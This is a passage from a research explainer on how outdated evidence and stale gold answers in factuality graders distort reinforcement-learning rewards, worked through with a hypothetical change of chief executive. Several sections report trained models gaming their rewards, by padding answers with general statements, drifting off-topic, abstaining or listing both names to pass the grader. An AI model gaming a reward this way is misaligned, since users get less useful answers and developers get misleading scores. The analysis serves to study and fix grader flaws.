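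Removing the mismatches raised the system's accuracy with the datasets' own evidence from 78% to 88% on AVeriTeC, from 73% to 81% on CoverBench and from 87% to 91% on FACTors. Accuracy would be expected to rise this much after deleting that many claims the system had failed, so the increases don't show that the removed labels were wrong. On AVeriTeC, for example, the system got 390 of 500 claims right, and 390 of the remaining 443 is 88%.

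### The missing count for long answers

All the counts so far concern short answers or single claims with stored labels. No published study appears to count the false penalties and false rewards that outdated evidence causes when a grader scores long answers. Several studies measure errors in such graders, but they don't separate out the errors that involve time.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) comes closest to showing how much the choice of evidence matters. In this study, VeriScore, which searches the web, matched the consensus of human annotators on 84% of claims. Checking claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead lowered factual precision by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers, and changed the methods' ranking. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Missing detail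 probably explains most of the difference, as it did for FActScore, but some of the unsupported claims could be about recent events.

At least one grader may wrongly accept claims more often than it wrongly rejects them. In a human review of *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, 76% of the errors were claims wrongly marked as supported. The paper attributes these errors to loosely related search results and doesn't say how many of the claims had once been true. About 10% of the extracted claims couldn't be verified because the original answer left out key details such as names or dates.

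Other studies mention time-related errors but don't give a rate. *CompareDR* (2026), which tests ways of grading long research reports, found that checking a report against its sources sometimes introduced errors from mismatched publication years. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives only examples of its verifier accepting outdated evidence. Niwa and colleagues labeled 1,913 claims by hand as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, with no separate label for claims that used to be true. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which grades short answers against Wikipedia, states that it did not test long answers or topics on which Wikipedia is out of date.

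The benchmark rates can't fill this gap because a gold answer is a single stored value, while a grader may find several pages from different years, and a long answer mixes changeable facts with many that never change. To count the errors, researchers would have to record the correct value of each changeable fact on the date of the question and compare it with the grader's verdict. Without that record, we can't tell whether many or almost none of the 16% of claims on which VeriScore and the annotators disagreed were about changed facts. The annotators may also have relied on outdated pages, which would hide some errors among the 84% of claims on which they agreed with VeriScore.

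## How does an outdated verdict become a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, developers use the grader's score as a reward and adjust the model to increase it. A false penalty therefore makes the model less likely to give the correct answer again. On a benchmark, the same penalty lowers the model's score but doesn't change the model.

### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Many factuality studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out how each answer compares with the others:

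advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Ren and colleagues, for example, check each answer against a knowledge base, so an answer with a larger share of verified facts gets a higher advantage. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep changes to the model gradual.

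An answer's advantage depends on how its reward differs from the other rewards in its group. If all the answers name Bob as head of Company X and the grader fails them all because of an old page, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the error. The error affects training when some answers name Bob and others name Alice or nobody. Recent changes are likely to produce such a mixture because the policy's training data contains years of text about Alice and only a little about Bob.

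### A reward for supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a reward built on VeriScore. If an answer has T claims and the search results support F of them, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

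The reward includes a relevance term because the policy learned to score well without being useful. In an early experiment, it answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. For the main model, the researchers set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, which leaves only precision and relevance in the reward.

The grader runs a live Google search for each claim. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, but running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds. Before training, the model's answers averaged about 46 claims, so one wrong verdict would change the reward by only about 0.02, roughly a fifth as much as the judge's preference.

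The judge, which is the original Llama model, also has a knowledge cutoff. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the policy's answer is better. If accuracy influences that decision, the judge may prefer an outdated answer that agrees with its own, regardless of what the live search found.

This training run probably contained few outdated verdicts. The researchers generated their prompts with a language model, and the examples they published are about topics like anti-reflective coatings and credit card interest. None are about who holds a position or what the latest figure is.

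### A reward for avoiding contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues use the contradiction rule described earlier as a training reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer scores 1 if the checker finds no conflict with the retrieved text and 0 if it finds any.

The evidence is collected before training starts. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. For each prompt, the response stored in WildChat is used to search Google, and up to ten of the returned pages are saved. Prompts with fewer than three pages are dropped. During training, the grader picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and the checker, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer being graded.

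The paper calls the stored response the "ground-truth response", although a chatbot wrote it. If that response names Alice, the search will favor pages that also name Alice, just as a search for a stale claim does. The saved pages stay the same throughout training. The policy goes through the prompts up to four times and writes eight answers to each prompt every time, so one old page can influence up to 32 rewards.

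Under the checker's instructions, a wrong name or date counts as an error, but leaving out information does not. The instructions contain nothing about the age of the pages.

### Eight answers and one old page

Suppose the policy is prompted for a short profile of Company X after Bob has replaced Alice as chief executive. It writes eight answers. Three name Bob, three name Alice and two don't mention the position. Everything else in the answers is accurate. The only saved page that covers the position is a 2023 interview with Alice.

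Under Binary RAR, the three answers naming Bob score 0 and the other five score 1, for an average of 0.625. Chen, Asai and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.484:

- Bob: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29
- Alice or nobody: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

Training therefore discourages the three current answers and encourages the three stale ones. The next table shows the advantages for the same eight answers when they are graded against different evidence.

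| Saved pages | Names Bob (3 answers) | Names Alice (3) | Names nobody (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only Alice | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Name both, and the checker fails any conflict | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Name both, and the checker follows the newer page | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Name neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that names nobody does at least as well as any other in every row. It does best when the evidence has mixed dates and the checker can't resolve the conflict.

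The first row assumes that the checker follows the old page, as models often did in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Those models also followed up-to-date documents almost every time, so a similar checker would produce good rewards if given a current page.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty larger when the current answer is rare. If only one of the eight answers names Bob, its advantage is −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. The penalty for stating a new fact would therefore be largest when the policy has only just begun to produce it.

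An old page doesn't change the score of an answer that contains another contradiction, because that score is already 0. Before training, about 62% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers were unsupported, so many answers would probably have failed anyway. As training removes other errors, the old page alone will determine whether more answers pass or fail.

### The same answers under the precision reward

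Suppose each answer has nine other claims, all supported, and the grader uses the precision term F / (T + 1). An answer that names a chief executive has ten claims, and one that doesn't has nine.

| Search results | Names Bob | Names Alice | Names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only Alice | 9/11 = 0.818 | 10/11 = 0.909 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| Support both | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Support only Bob | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
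| Support neither | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.900 |

In the first row, the stale answer scores highest and the current answer scores lowest. The stale answer scores slightly higher than the answer that names nobody because of the extra 1 in the denominator. Without that 1, both would score 100%.

In the second row, the search has found both old and new pages, so a checker that applies the support rule literally passes both names. Live search can therefore keep the reward from wrongly penalizing the current answer, but the reward still gives the policy no reason to prefer Bob to Alice.

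With the same eight answers, the advantages in the first row are −0.055 for Bob, +0.036 for Alice and +0.027 for nobody. (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use four answers per prompt.) The advantages are small because the researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. If they did, the advantages would be −1.29, +0.86 and +0.64, about the same size as under Binary RAR. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a disagreement over one claim into a strong training signal if the answers are otherwise alike.

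The relevance term can also reverse the ranking. A current answer that the judge prefers scores 0.818 + 0.1 = 0.918, slightly more than a stale answer that it doesn't prefer. With longer answers, the judge's preference would outweigh the error more easily.

### When the evidence is newer than the policy

Whether outdated evidence does harm depends on what the policy has already learned. Bob replaced Alice in March 2025, so there are four possibilities.

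| Policy's knowledge ends | Evidence dates from | Policy mostly names | Evidence names | Reward pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | December 2025 | Alice | Bob | Bob or nobody |
| December 2025 | 2024 | Bob | Alice | Alice or nobody |
| December 2025 | December 2025 | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| 2024 | 2024 | Alice | Alice | Alice |

In the first row, the evidence is newer than the policy's knowledge and corrects it. In the second, the evidence is older and trains the policy to return to an outdated value. The grader and its instructions could be identical in both rows.

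The correction in the first row is limited because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. A policy whose knowledge ends in 2024 is unlikely to name Bob. If none of its answers name him, the ones that leave out the chief executive will score best, so the policy can learn to drop Alice's name without learning Bob's.

The published experiments differ in whether the evidence is newer than the policy's knowledge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used live search after Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so their evidence was probably newer in most cases. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, which came out in 2025, the same year as their paper, so some of their saved pages are probably newer than the policy's knowledge and others older. Huang and Chen used a Wikipedia copy from December 2021 for a paper published in 2024, which makes the harmful case, where the evidence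 is older than the policy's knowledge, more likely.

Live search doesn't guarantee newer evidence for every fact, though, since it can still return the 2023 interview with Alice.

### Why a low error rate can hide the problem

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many wrong rewards if they are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors in training, describes their effect with one number:

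J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A grader can reward an incorrect answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). If these errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the group comparison gives a learning signal J times its normal strength, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. When both rates are 5%, J is 0.9, so the signal is slightly weaker but still pushes the policy in the right direction.

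Outdated evidence can reverse the training signal without weakening it. Suppose the old interview is the only evidence, and consider only the answers that name a chief executive. The grader rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one, so both error rates are 100% and J is −1 for this fact. The average J over thousands of facts could still be close to 1.

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword, because a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. Here, the property is the name "Alice". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added errors of this kind to training, including a reward for any answer that contained a chosen keyword. Systematic false positives made performance level off or collapse, while random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. None of the added errors involved dates.

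### CorVer: counting names in a fixed corpus

Some researchers compute rewards from a fixed source to avoid the computation a language model checker requires. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CorVer, which trains models to answer short factual questions. On two Qwen3 models, a full training run took 1 hour 49 minutes on average, compared with 10 to 19 hours for four other methods.

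CorVer scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A small model extracts the subject, relation and object, and CorVer then discards the relation. From "Bob is the CEO of Company X", it keeps only "Bob" and "Company X".

| Times the pair appears together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
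| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The count is a rough guide to accuracy. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with a count of 20 or more were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. CorVer therefore penalizes some true sentences. Some of these might be about recent events, but the researchers didn't record why the count was zero.

If a fact changed after the Wikipedia copy was made, the counts favor the old value. Alice and Company X may appear together hundreds of times, which gives a reward of +0.1. Bob and Company X may never appear together, which gives a reward of −0.2, unless Bob already had another job there.

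A newer copy of Wikipedia would raise Bob's count but wouldn't lower Alice's much, because articles keep information about the past. CorVer can't distinguish a current chief executive from a former one because it ignores the relation and the date. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "The Philadelphia Flyers last won the Stanley Cup in 1975" earned +0.1 because the pair "Philadelphia Flyers" and "Stanley Cup" has a count of 12,323. The year isn't part of the pair, so a sentence with the wrong year would have earned the same reward.

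The researchers tested a version that also searched for words from the relation when the count was high. Models trained with it answered 61.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 66.2% with the simpler rule.

### The gold answer matters more than the count

CorVer combines the sentence rewards with a larger reward for the final answer. An answer that matches the stored gold answer gets +2, and any other answer, including "I don't know", gets −1. A correctly formatted answer gets another +1. The table gives the total reward for one-sentence answers, excluding the reasoning before them. It assumes the Wikipedia copy is from before March 2025.

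| Answer | Gold answer is still Alice | Gold answer updated to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice is the CEO of Company X" | 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1 | −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| "Bob is the CEO of Company X" | −1 + 1 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 2 + 1 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| "I don't know" | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Updating the gold answer corrects the ranking even though the Wikipedia copy is still old, so for short questions like these, updating the gold answers matters far more than updating the corpus.

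Fan and colleagues argue that the two rewards compensate for each other, because a correct but rarely mentioned fact still earns the reward for a correct answer. This works for obscure facts, but when a fact has changed, the gold answer and the corpus can both be out of date, and the two rewards' errors then add up.

The gold answers come from WebQuestions, published in 2013, and a version of Natural Questions, published in 2019. Both datasets predate every model Fan and colleagues trained. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, at least 3.6% of Natural Questions had outdated gold answers.

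The way Fan and colleagues chose their 6,621 training questions may have raised that share. They sampled several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and favored questions that it got right only some of the time. If a gold answer is outdated and the model always gives the current one, every answer counts as wrong and the question probably drops out. But if the model gives the old value in some answers and the new value in others, the question looks useful for training and stays in. An outdated gold answer can do the most harm on these questions, because the group contains both values.

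Other rewards for refusing change the ranking further. When Fan and colleagues tested Ren and colleagues' method for comparison, a refusal earned +1. If the gold answer is outdated, the correct name is marked wrong and earns −1, two points less than "I don't know".

### Checklists built once and reused

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also do the slow checking in advance, but for long answers. For each training question, the original model writes eight answers, and another model splits them into claims. A checker compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia from 16 July 2025 and labels it as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the information available. The most important supported claims become a checklist for that question, averaging about 11 items for the 14-billion-parameter model.

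During training, a small model marks each item as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow:

recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory).

A third reward covers claims outside the checklist. It comes from a truthfulness model, which the researchers trained on the supported and refuted claims to predict whether a claim is true without looking anything up. In the best-performing mix, recall and precision each had a weight of one quarter and truthfulness one half.

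The system treats a changed fact differently depending on when it changed. Suppose the original model's knowledge ends in 2024, so it names Alice as chief executive. The July 2025 copy of Wikipedia names Bob, so the checker refutes the claim about Alice. Her name stays off the checklist, and the truthfulness model is trained to treat the claim as false. Bob's name stays off too, because the original model never suggested it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the policy to express what it already knows rather than learn new facts.

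Suppose Dana replaces Bob in November 2025, and someone trains a newer model using a checklist that names Bob. If the checklist has ten items and each answer gets the other nine right, the rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Recall | Precision | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Bob (stale) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.500 |
| Names nobody | 9/10 | 9/9 | 0.475 |
| Names Dana (current) | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.450 |

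The order is the same as under the precision reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, although this system never runs a search during training. The total leaves out the truthfulness model's score, which would probably widen the gap because that model was trained using the same Wikipedia copy.

This was unlikely to happen often in the original experiments. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the Wikipedia copy was newer than what the models had learned. But they describe the checklists and reward models as "permanently reusable", including for other training runs and model sizes. Preparing them takes about 20 hours, and computing rewards then takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Each reuse adds to the time saved, but the next policy is also more likely to have learned something the checklist has wrong.

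Li and colleagues' evaluation might not reveal such an error. They considered FActScore's original Wikipedia copy outdated and replaced it with the same July 2025 copy they had used to build the checklists. A policy that learned from the checklist to name Bob would get credit for naming him in the evaluation.

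## What does a model trained on such rewards learn about recent facts?

No published experiment appears to answer this question directly. Answering it would require training the same model twice with the same prompts and reward, changing only the date of the evidence, and then testing both versions on facts that changed between those dates. For now, we have predictions based on how the rewards work and studies of trained models that measured something similar.

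### Five ways to answer

Training reinforces whatever way of answering scores well. When a fact has changed, such as Bob replacing Alice as head of Company X, at least five ways of answering could score well.

| What the answer contains | What favors it |
|---|---|
| The old value ("Alice is the CEO") | Evidence or a gold answer that names only Alice |
| Nothing about the position | A contradiction rule, or a precision reward when either name is likely to fail |
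| "I don't know" | A reward that scores a refusal above a wrong answer, such as Binary RAR |
| A date ("In 2023, Alice was the CEO") | A checker that compares dates, with evidence that covers 2023 |
| Both names ("Alice or Bob") | A support rule, when the search finds a page for each name |

Apart from the first, none of these answers is false, but none tells the user plainly that Bob is in charge.

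A claim that includes its date stays true when the fact changes, but the policy gains nothing by including the date if the grader drops it when extracting the claim. None of the rewards described so far requires the most recent value either, so a policy could learn to give safe answers that include a date but are years old.

Listing both names is riskier, because a strict contradiction rule fails the whole answer.

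### When a claim is worth the risk

The precision reward sets a simple threshold for including a claim. Suppose an answer has T claims and F of them pass, so its score is F / (T + 1). Adding a claim that has a probability p of passing changes the expected score to (F + p) / (T + 2). This is an improvement only if

p > F / (T + 1),

so a claim is worth adding only if its chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score.

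The threshold therefore rises as the policy improves. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, answers averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims before training, which puts the threshold at about 50%. After training on precision alone, they averaged 30.0 and 10.1, which puts it at about 73%. If mixed-date search results let "Bob is the CEO" pass 60% of the time, the claim would raise the score at the start of training and lower it at the end. Adding a reward for detail, at the larger of the two weights the researchers tried, lowers the threshold only from 73% to about 64%.

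Under Binary RAR, an extra claim can never raise an answer's score. If the claim has a probability q of contradicting the saved pages, independently of any other errors, adding it changes the answer's chance of scoring 1 from p to p(1 − q). Only the penalty for drifting from the original model favors keeping the claim.

### Less relevant answers

These predictions are about changed facts, but the experiments measured answers on all kinds of subjects. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks for models that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with different rewards. The last column gives the results of GPT-4o's comparison of each model's answers with those of the original model.

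| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The researchers warn that a reward for precision alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers. The model in the second row avoided this, making fewer claims in total but more supported ones. Its problem was relevance, since GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, because the policy padded its answers with correct but general statements that had little to do with the question.

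The answer about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law fits the same pattern, but the researchers present it as a weakness of any reward without a relevance term, so we can't attribute it to precision alone.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a model with a VeriScore reward, and it similarly shifted toward correct but superficial statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model they trained with Binary RAR scored 53.9.

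General statements are easier to support than details about a person or company, and they change less often. A model that favors them would probably mention fewer recent facts, but neither group of researchers counted the omitted facts.

### More "I don't know"

Binary RAR had a clearer effect on short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain. They tested it on PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The average share of wrong answers across the two benchmarks fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

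| | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before training | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers after training | 26.8% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" after training | 55.2% | 27.5% |
| Correct when required to guess, before training | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Correct when required to guess, after training | 20.6% | 48.8% |

The improvement came from abstention. The share of correct answers fell slightly, to about 18% on PopQA and 44% on GPQA. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the trained model did about as well as the original, so training had made it answer less often without removing its knowledge. If training against outdated pages led a model to stop naming Bob, his name might likewise remain in the model and come out when a user pressed for an answer.

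None of these results is split by how recent the fact is, and neither benchmark focuses on facts that change. We therefore can't tell whether the trained model abstained more often on recent facts than on equally difficult old ones.

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the dropped claims were therefore unsupported. Most were probably false, but a true claim about something recent would also have counted as unsupported if the evidence was too old.

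The size of these effects depends on the model. *Only Say What You Know* reran both kinds of reward with different prompts and a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Neither reward changed the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by more than one point, but each raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than six. The combined score penalizes dropped detail, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

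### Search-R1 and its 2018 Wikipedia

Search agents are models that run their own searches before answering. During training, both the pages an agent reads and the gold answer used to determine its reward can be outdated.

Search-R1, a widely used method for training such agents, has this problem. Its agents learned by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from two older benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *SearchGym*. They had a language model audit this training data, and it flagged 20.6% of the questions. The largest group, 12.75% of the data, was "time sensitive". The other flagged questions were unclear, factually wrong or in a mixture of languages.

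One flagged question asks where the Indian economy ranks by nominal GDP. The gold answer is "seventh", but Zhang and colleagues give the current answer as "fourth". Another asks how many times the University of Georgia has won its athletic conference championship, with a gold answer of 13 and a current answer of 16. An agent that gives the current answer to either question gets no reward.

The 12.75% is the share of questions whose answers can change, and many of their gold answers may still be right. In their audit, Jiang and colleagues found that at least 35% of the time-sensitive gold answers in Natural Questions were outdated. If the same share applied to Search-R1, about 4% to 5% of its training questions would have an outdated gold answer.

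Zhang and colleagues argue that such questions penalize correct reasoning and, because they don't name a year, make the agent guess which year's figure to report. But the agent may also learn from them to report what it finds rather than rely on newer knowledge from its original training. The reward often favors this habit because the Wikipedia copy and the gold answers are about the same age. With up-to-date pages, the same habit would produce up-to-date answers.

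Combining old gold answers with live search is the greater danger. An agent would find "fourth" on a current page, report it and lose the reward, which would teach it to distrust such pages.

The scoring method also matters. Zhang and colleagues train their own agents with a score based on the words an answer shares with the gold answer. If the gold answer is "seventh", the reply "seventh or fourth" has one matching word out of three and contains the whole gold answer, for a score of

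2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

The reply "fourth" scores 0. A reward like this favors listing both values if the policy can't tell which one the gold answer has.

### What the comparison of agents measures

To avoid bad labels, Zhang and colleagues built SearchGym, a fictional world with about 3,600 documents and 41,000 questions whose answers are always in the documents. The next table compares an agent trained there with two Search-R1 agents, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The SearchGym agent and one Search-R1 agent were trained with GRPO, and the other Search-R1 agent was trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

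| Agent | Natural Questions | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with PPO | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| SearchGym | 53.7% | 58.6% |

SearchGym's higher average doesn't show how well the agents handle current facts, because all of them took this test with the 2018 Wikipedia copy and the benchmarks' old gold answers. The SearchGym agent also had other advantages, since it could open full pages and had practiced on questions that took up to 12 steps to answer. Its training included some old data too, because it ended with 200 steps on ordinary benchmark questions and the 2018 copy.

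Its lead over the PPO agent came mostly from questions that combine several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, it scored 74.4% and the PPO agent 56.7%. The two scored almost the same on Natural Questions, one of the sources of Search-R1's outdated labels, but an agent that had learned the old gold answers would have an advantage on a test graded against them.

The paper also includes two versions of another agent, ASearcher, one trained with local text and one with the live web. Both then searched the live web to answer difficult research questions. On GAIA, the web-trained version solved 38.8% and the local-text version 26.2%, but on xbench-DeepSearch the local-text version led 43% to 32%. Neither version did consistently better, even though local text and the live web differ in much more than age.

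### A rival explanation for the collapse

In Search-R1's public training logs, the reward rises, becomes unstable and then collapses after about 160 steps. Zhang and colleagues blame the faulty gold answers and note that the reward rose steadily in their own clean environment. If they are right, outdated labels can ruin a training run as well as teach a few wrong facts.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the collapse to the GRPO algorithm instead. GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage, including the opening search query, but a wrong answer often begins with a good search. By step 140 of their run, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers returned the same documents as that of a correct one. Penalizing the wrong answers therefore made good searches less likely too. The probability of correct answers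 fell slowly at first, even while the reward was rising, and then sharply until training broke down.

Deng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that resists these falls in probability. It stabilized training and raised average benchmark scores over ordinary GRPO by a relative 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 45% for a 3-billion-parameter one. They also note that PPO is comparatively stable in this setting. In the table above, Search-R1 scored 13 points higher with PPO than with GRPO, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 3 points lower with PPO.

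A change to the algorithm prevented the collapse, so faulty gold answers are unlikely to be the whole cause. They could still make it worse. The searches that outdated gold answers wrongly penalize are often good ones, and Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to penalizing good searches. They didn't test whether correcting the labels would help.

### Facts from 2021 and 2025

If training on old data made agents worse at recent facts, their advantage over untrained models should shrink as the facts get newer. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) allows a rough check. It compares copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, to produce 300 questions about entries added or changed between September and December 2021, and another 300 for May to August 2025. One new fact, for example, is that Brazil will host the 2026 ICLR conference.

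The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each set, with 2021 first. The models in the last two columns had live Google search. The untrained models received search results, while the Search-R1 agents chose when to search and what to search for.

| Model | No search | Untrained, with search | Search-R1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 / 3.3 | 26.7 / 13.2 | 44.9 / 18.8 |
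| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 / 2.8 | 36.3 / 16.1 | 38.0 / 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 / 6.1 | 40.3 / 22.4 | 51.2 / 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 / 7.0 | 52.8 / 26.6 | 54.8 / 28.4 |

On the 2025 questions, the Search-R1 agents kept 42% to 55% of their 2021 accuracy, and the untrained models with search kept 44% to 56%. By this measure, training on old Wikipedia pages and old gold answers did not visibly worsen the drop.

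Results on the simplest questions, which ask for a single fact, weakly suggest the opposite. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored slightly higher than the untrained model on the 2021 set (68.7% to 66.0%) but lower on the 2025 set (28.0% to 35.3%). The 14-billion-parameter agent also went from level with the untrained model to behind it, but neither of the smaller agents showed this change. The 7-billion-parameter agent's seven-point gap on the 2025 set is only 11 questions out of 150, so it may be chance. Another possible reason is that the agents could skip the search and answer from memory, while the untrained models always had search results to read.

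Several things other than training could explain the overall drop. All the models knew less about 2025, as their scores without search show. Search may also have worked less well, because many of the single-fact questions were about new or obscure subjects with little coverage online. The researchers acknowledge that the 2025 questions may have been harder. The dates are also inexact, since an editor can add a fact to Wikidata long after it became true.

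### Searching, or confirming a guess

An agent can give an old answer even if no reward taught it to, because it may start from what it remembers. For example, in the tests by Walters and colleagues, the agent that endorsed PayPal's former chief executive had searched for that person's name. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigated how common this is using BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that normally take many searches.

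Without search tools, models still answered between 20% and 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search, more than half of every model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search found useful evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

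In another test, the researchers left the search engine running but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this search engine. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses. Scores may also have dropped because agents that found no support for their guesses declined to answer, which is reasonable but scores nothing.

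When a fact has changed, an agent that starts from its own guess would search for Alice and find pages that confirm her name. LiveBrowseComp doesn't test whether an agent can give up an outdated answer like this. Its 335 questions test whether an agent can find new information, since they depend on facts published in the previous 90 days, and it excludes questions whose answers might change.

On these questions, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both benchmarks (31% and 30%), so the new questions probably weren't much harder to research. Missing knowledge is enough to explain the drop, and the study didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

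Some rewards encourage models to rely on memory. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trains models to answer questions about images, and it gives a correct answer a lower reward if the model searched for it, to discourage unnecessary searches. If the gold answer is out of date, a model that remembers the old value and answers without searching gets the highest reward.

### Changing only the date of the answers

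The closest work to a direct experiment uses ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables that list different answers for different years. Every question had at least five answers between 2000 and 2023.

The researchers first tested LLaMa2, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in September 2022. Its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019, so it tended to give outdated values even though its training data included newer text. They then fine-tuned it on questions with the answers for one chosen year, without mentioning the year, and tested it on questions from different Wikipedia pages.

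Training on answers from 2022 improved the model's score on that year's answers by up to 62% in relative terms. Training on answers from 2010 raised its score on the 2010 answers to as much as 2.8 times that of the original model. The date of the training answers also affected how the model answered questions it hadn't trained on. Outdated labels could therefore teach a model to prefer older values in general, not just a few wrong facts. Up-to-date labels could likewise make a model use more of the recent knowledge it already has.

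Like reinforcement learning, the experiment mostly strengthened answers the model could already give, because Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues chose the 5,000 training questions for which the model's own sampled answers came closest to the target. But all their examples pointed to the same year. In a factuality training run, only a small share of the rewards might favor an old value, and the rest would favor a new one or have nothing to do with dates. We don't know how large that share has to be before the model develops a general preference for old values.

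They also trained a version to begin each answer with the year its knowledge came from. This shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to attach dates to its answers, at least if the training examples contain them. Nobody appears to have shown that a factuality reward alone produces the same behavior.

### Why the effect may be small

The main reason to expect a small effect is that few prompts are involved. By the estimate above, about one in twenty of Search-R1's training questions has an outdated gold answer, and the synthetic prompts of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues probably include even fewer questions about changing facts. Even on the affected prompts, an outdated verdict affects training only if the policy gives different answers to the same prompt.

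The penalty for drifting from the original model is weak protection against outdated evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues subtract β times the drift, measured by KL divergence, from the reward, with β = 0.001 for Qwen3-8B. Suppose the original model names Bob in three of every eight answers, and an old page makes those answers score 0 while the others score 1. A model that stops naming Bob but otherwise stays the same raises its average reward from 0.625 to 1. Its drift is −ln(0.625) ≈ 0.47, so the penalty is 0.00047, about 800 times smaller than the gain.

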